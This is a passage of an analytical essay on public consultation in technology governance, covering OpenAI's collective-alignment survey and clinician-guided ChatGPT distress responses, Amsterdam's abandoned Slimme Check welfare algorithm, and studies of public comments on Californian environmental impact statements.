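OpenAI's exercise started from an existing document, its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted changes based on some of the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on an AI news site, reports 80% agreement and identifies one change, to the guidance on political content.

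High agreement tells us little if most of the questions concern behaviour that hardly anyone disputes. A company can then report broad support even if people strongly reject its position on the few difficult cases. The disagreements are therefore more useful than the average, and OpenAI was right to use them. But OpenAI also decided which disagreements justified a change, so participants advised the company without sharing in the decision.

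OpenAI directly connects the new wording to the survey, which is evidence that it used the results. This is weaker evidence that the survey was necessary for the change. OpenAI reports that it has revised the Spec substantially since the first version in 2024 as it has learned from users and public feedback, so it might have changed the political guidance anyway. The new wording also has to influence training before it affects users. OpenAI uses the Spec to guide training and evaluation, but the revision doesn't prove that ChatGPT answers political questions differently.

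Anthropic and OpenAI both asked people how a model should behave, a question people can answer without knowing anything the developer doesn't. Neither company designed its exercise mainly to discover harms.

### Clinicians' advice on distress

In October 2025, OpenAI reported a much larger effect from working with specialists. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped the company teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm a conversation and direct people to professional care. The company says this reduced the share of replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

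OpenAI already knew about the harm that the clinicians helped it address. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was already working on better tests for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5. It released the improved model on 3 October. The clinicians helped define a good reply and improve the model's behaviour, so this case is mainly about how a company used expert advice.

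OpenAI made the measurements itself. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* says the reduction is based on expert review and on the company's own taxonomies, which are detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. Clinicians are better qualified than most engineers to judge such replies. But when a company writes the definitions, trains a model to meet them and then measures the result against them, it mainly tests whether the training worked, not whether people in distress are better off.

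The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by 89% for psychosis (from 73% to 8%) and by 61% for suicide (from 23% to 9%). Both reductions lie outside the headline range of 65% to 80%, which probably comes from a different measurement.

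These percentages also don't measure the rate of bad replies in ordinary use. OpenAI notes that it made the tests difficult on purpose and built them around cases its existing models handled imperfectly. Such cases leave the most room for improvement, and they can't show whether the new model does worse in conversations the old one handled well, for example by treating ordinary sadness as an emergency.

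The improvement on the hard cases is too large to dismiss, but no control model had the same additional training without the clinicians' advice, so OpenAI's engineers might have achieved some of it alone. The experts also differ from the people they were speaking for. A psychiatrist can recognise a dangerous reply to someone who is suicidal, but people who have been suicidal may be better at spotting a helpful-sounding reply that would make them close the app.

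OpenAI later worked on signs of risk that emerge gradually over a conversation, focusing on self-harm and harm to others. It tested summaries that carry safety information forward and found, again through internal testing, that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam spent three years developing Slimme Check, an algorithm to help decide which applications for social assistance needed investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the version planned for a pilot used 15 data points, was trained on past cases, and labelled each application as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the result.

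The city consulted its Participatieraad, a participation council of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives that advised it on work and benefits. The city's account of the project, published on the research site Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the council as representing the people most affected. The table follows that account.

| Date | Step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | The development team explains the algorithm's purpose, data and bias analysis to the council | Gives members enough detail to object to particular variables |
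| March 2022 | The council advises the city to stop | The team removes variables that could discriminate and takes more care with personal data, but continues |
| April to August 2023 | The city runs a pilot | Suggests better performance and fewer false alarms, but does not settle whether the algorithm discriminates |
| Early November 2023 | Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the team had asked for advice, recommends stopping | Concludes that the algorithm's usefulness does not justify the risk of unequal treatment |
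| November 2023 | Alderman Groot Wassink ends development | Makes the decision, because the city cannot be certain of preventing discrimination |
| April 2024 | The city council agrees | Confirms the decision |

The development team had analysed the algorithm for bias before it met the participation council, so it already knew that discrimination was a possible harm. The council identified specific variables of concern, such as year of birth, and argued that treating someone's age as a sign of possible fraud was itself discriminatory. Its members also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to detect irregularities in a small percentage of applications, and they objected to the lack of democratic control. A bias test could not have produced these last two objections, because they concern what the city is entitled to do to its residents.

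The team acted on the objections it could meet by changing the algorithm, but not on the advice to abandon it. Consultation therefore clearly affected the design in 2022, but its effect on the cancellation 20 months later is less certain.

By then the alderman had an inconclusive bias analysis and a recommendation from an outside expert. Either might have been enough to stop the project, since he required certainty that the algorithm would not discriminate by accident. According to the city's account, the politicians' concerns reflected those of the participation council, but the politicians may have reached them independently. The council may have made them more alert to discrimination. Removing the most objectionable variables may also have prolonged the project.

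The pilot tested whether deleting the variables answered the council's criticism. Without the pilot, the team could have claimed that it did. In the pilot, the revised version did better on other measures but left the main question open, and the alderman treated that uncertainty as a reason to stop. A company with the same results could have emphasised the fall in false alarms.

Further repairs might not have satisfied the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who depended on benefits were the most sceptical about letting AI make welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic objection. A survey of the whole population would have produced a more favourable answer, so a consultation's findings can depend largely on who is asked.

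Amsterdam's is the only one of the four cases in which affected people rejected a whole application and the owner eventually abandoned it. A politician who answered to an elected council made the decision. The participation council, which Amsterdam discontinued in 2024, could only advise.

### Evidence from environmental assessment

Researchers have studied public participation in environmental decisions for much longer than consultation on AI systems. Beierle and Cayford's 2002 review of 239 cases is among the best-known favourable evidence. In *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (2019), Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, drawing partly on Beierle's work, report that plans made with stakeholders are more comprehensive, less likely to overlook important environmental concerns and easier to carry out, but that these benefits depend heavily on how the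 organisers run the process. Reviews of case studies may also make participation look better than it usually is, because people are more likely to write up projects where it had some effect.

Ulibarri and colleagues examined a weaker form of participation, the period in which anyone can comment on a draft environmental impact statement. They found 47 water and energy projects in California whose final statements appeared between 2012 and 2017, of which 27 had a draft, public comments and a final version available. The median length was 475 pages for drafts and 520 for final versions.

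The researchers trained a program to recognise sentences about seven subjects: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, appearance, social and cultural effects, and climate change. They then measured how much of each document was about each one. If agencies had taken the public's concerns into account, the final statements should have given more space to the subjects that commenters emphasised.

The comments often had a different emphasis from the draft, but there was no statistically significant change between draft and final versions for any of the seven subjects. An earlier study that Ulibarri and colleagues cite found that more than half of submitted comments received only minimal acknowledgement, with the share reaching up to 80% at some agencies.

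This measure could miss important changes. An agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered species without using more words. Ulibarri and colleagues did not notice major reversals in the documents they read by hand, but they read only some of the documents this way. They also left out the appendices in which agencies reply to comments. With only 27 projects, the study could also miss a modest average shift.

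Another, more favourable explanation is that the draft may already reflect public concerns. Agencies often ask the public and other authorities which subjects to cover before they write a draft, and experienced officials can predict many objections. In that case, a study that starts with the draft would miss the consultation's main effect. Similarly, a study of Amsterdam's case that compared only the pilot with the final decision would miss the variables that the team had removed a year earlier.

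The lesson about timing applies most easily to AI. By the time an agency published its draft, usually only one or two options were still realistic. A company that shows patients a finished chatbot puts them in a similar position. Ulibarri and colleagues also cite a study in which an impact statement had little influence on regulators' decisions, but the working group formed to prepare it did. Repeated contact with decision-makers may therefore achieve more than a single round of comments, as joint design assumes.

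The environmental research also shows that businesses submit more comments than their share of the population would suggest, and that organised groups are more likely than individual residents to receive a substantive reply. An open call about the health chatbot could similarly attract more hospitals and insurers than patients, so the company would have to check who had replied before treating the answers as public opinion.

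Other parts of the evidence apply less well to AI. A dam affects people around one site who know the river, while the people affected by a general-purpose model are scattered. But software is easier to change than a dam. A developer can remove a variable or reword a rule after a late objection, although it can also reverse the change in a later update. Consultation changed little in the Californian statements even though the agencies had to answer comments, so there is no reason to expect more from a developer that does not have to reply to participants.

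The agencies' duty to publish their drafts and replies also made the study possible, because researchers could compare what an agency wrote before and after consultation with what people told it. A developer could allow the same check by publishing its draft rules, the responses and the revised rules, along with the model's results on the same test prompts before and after the change.
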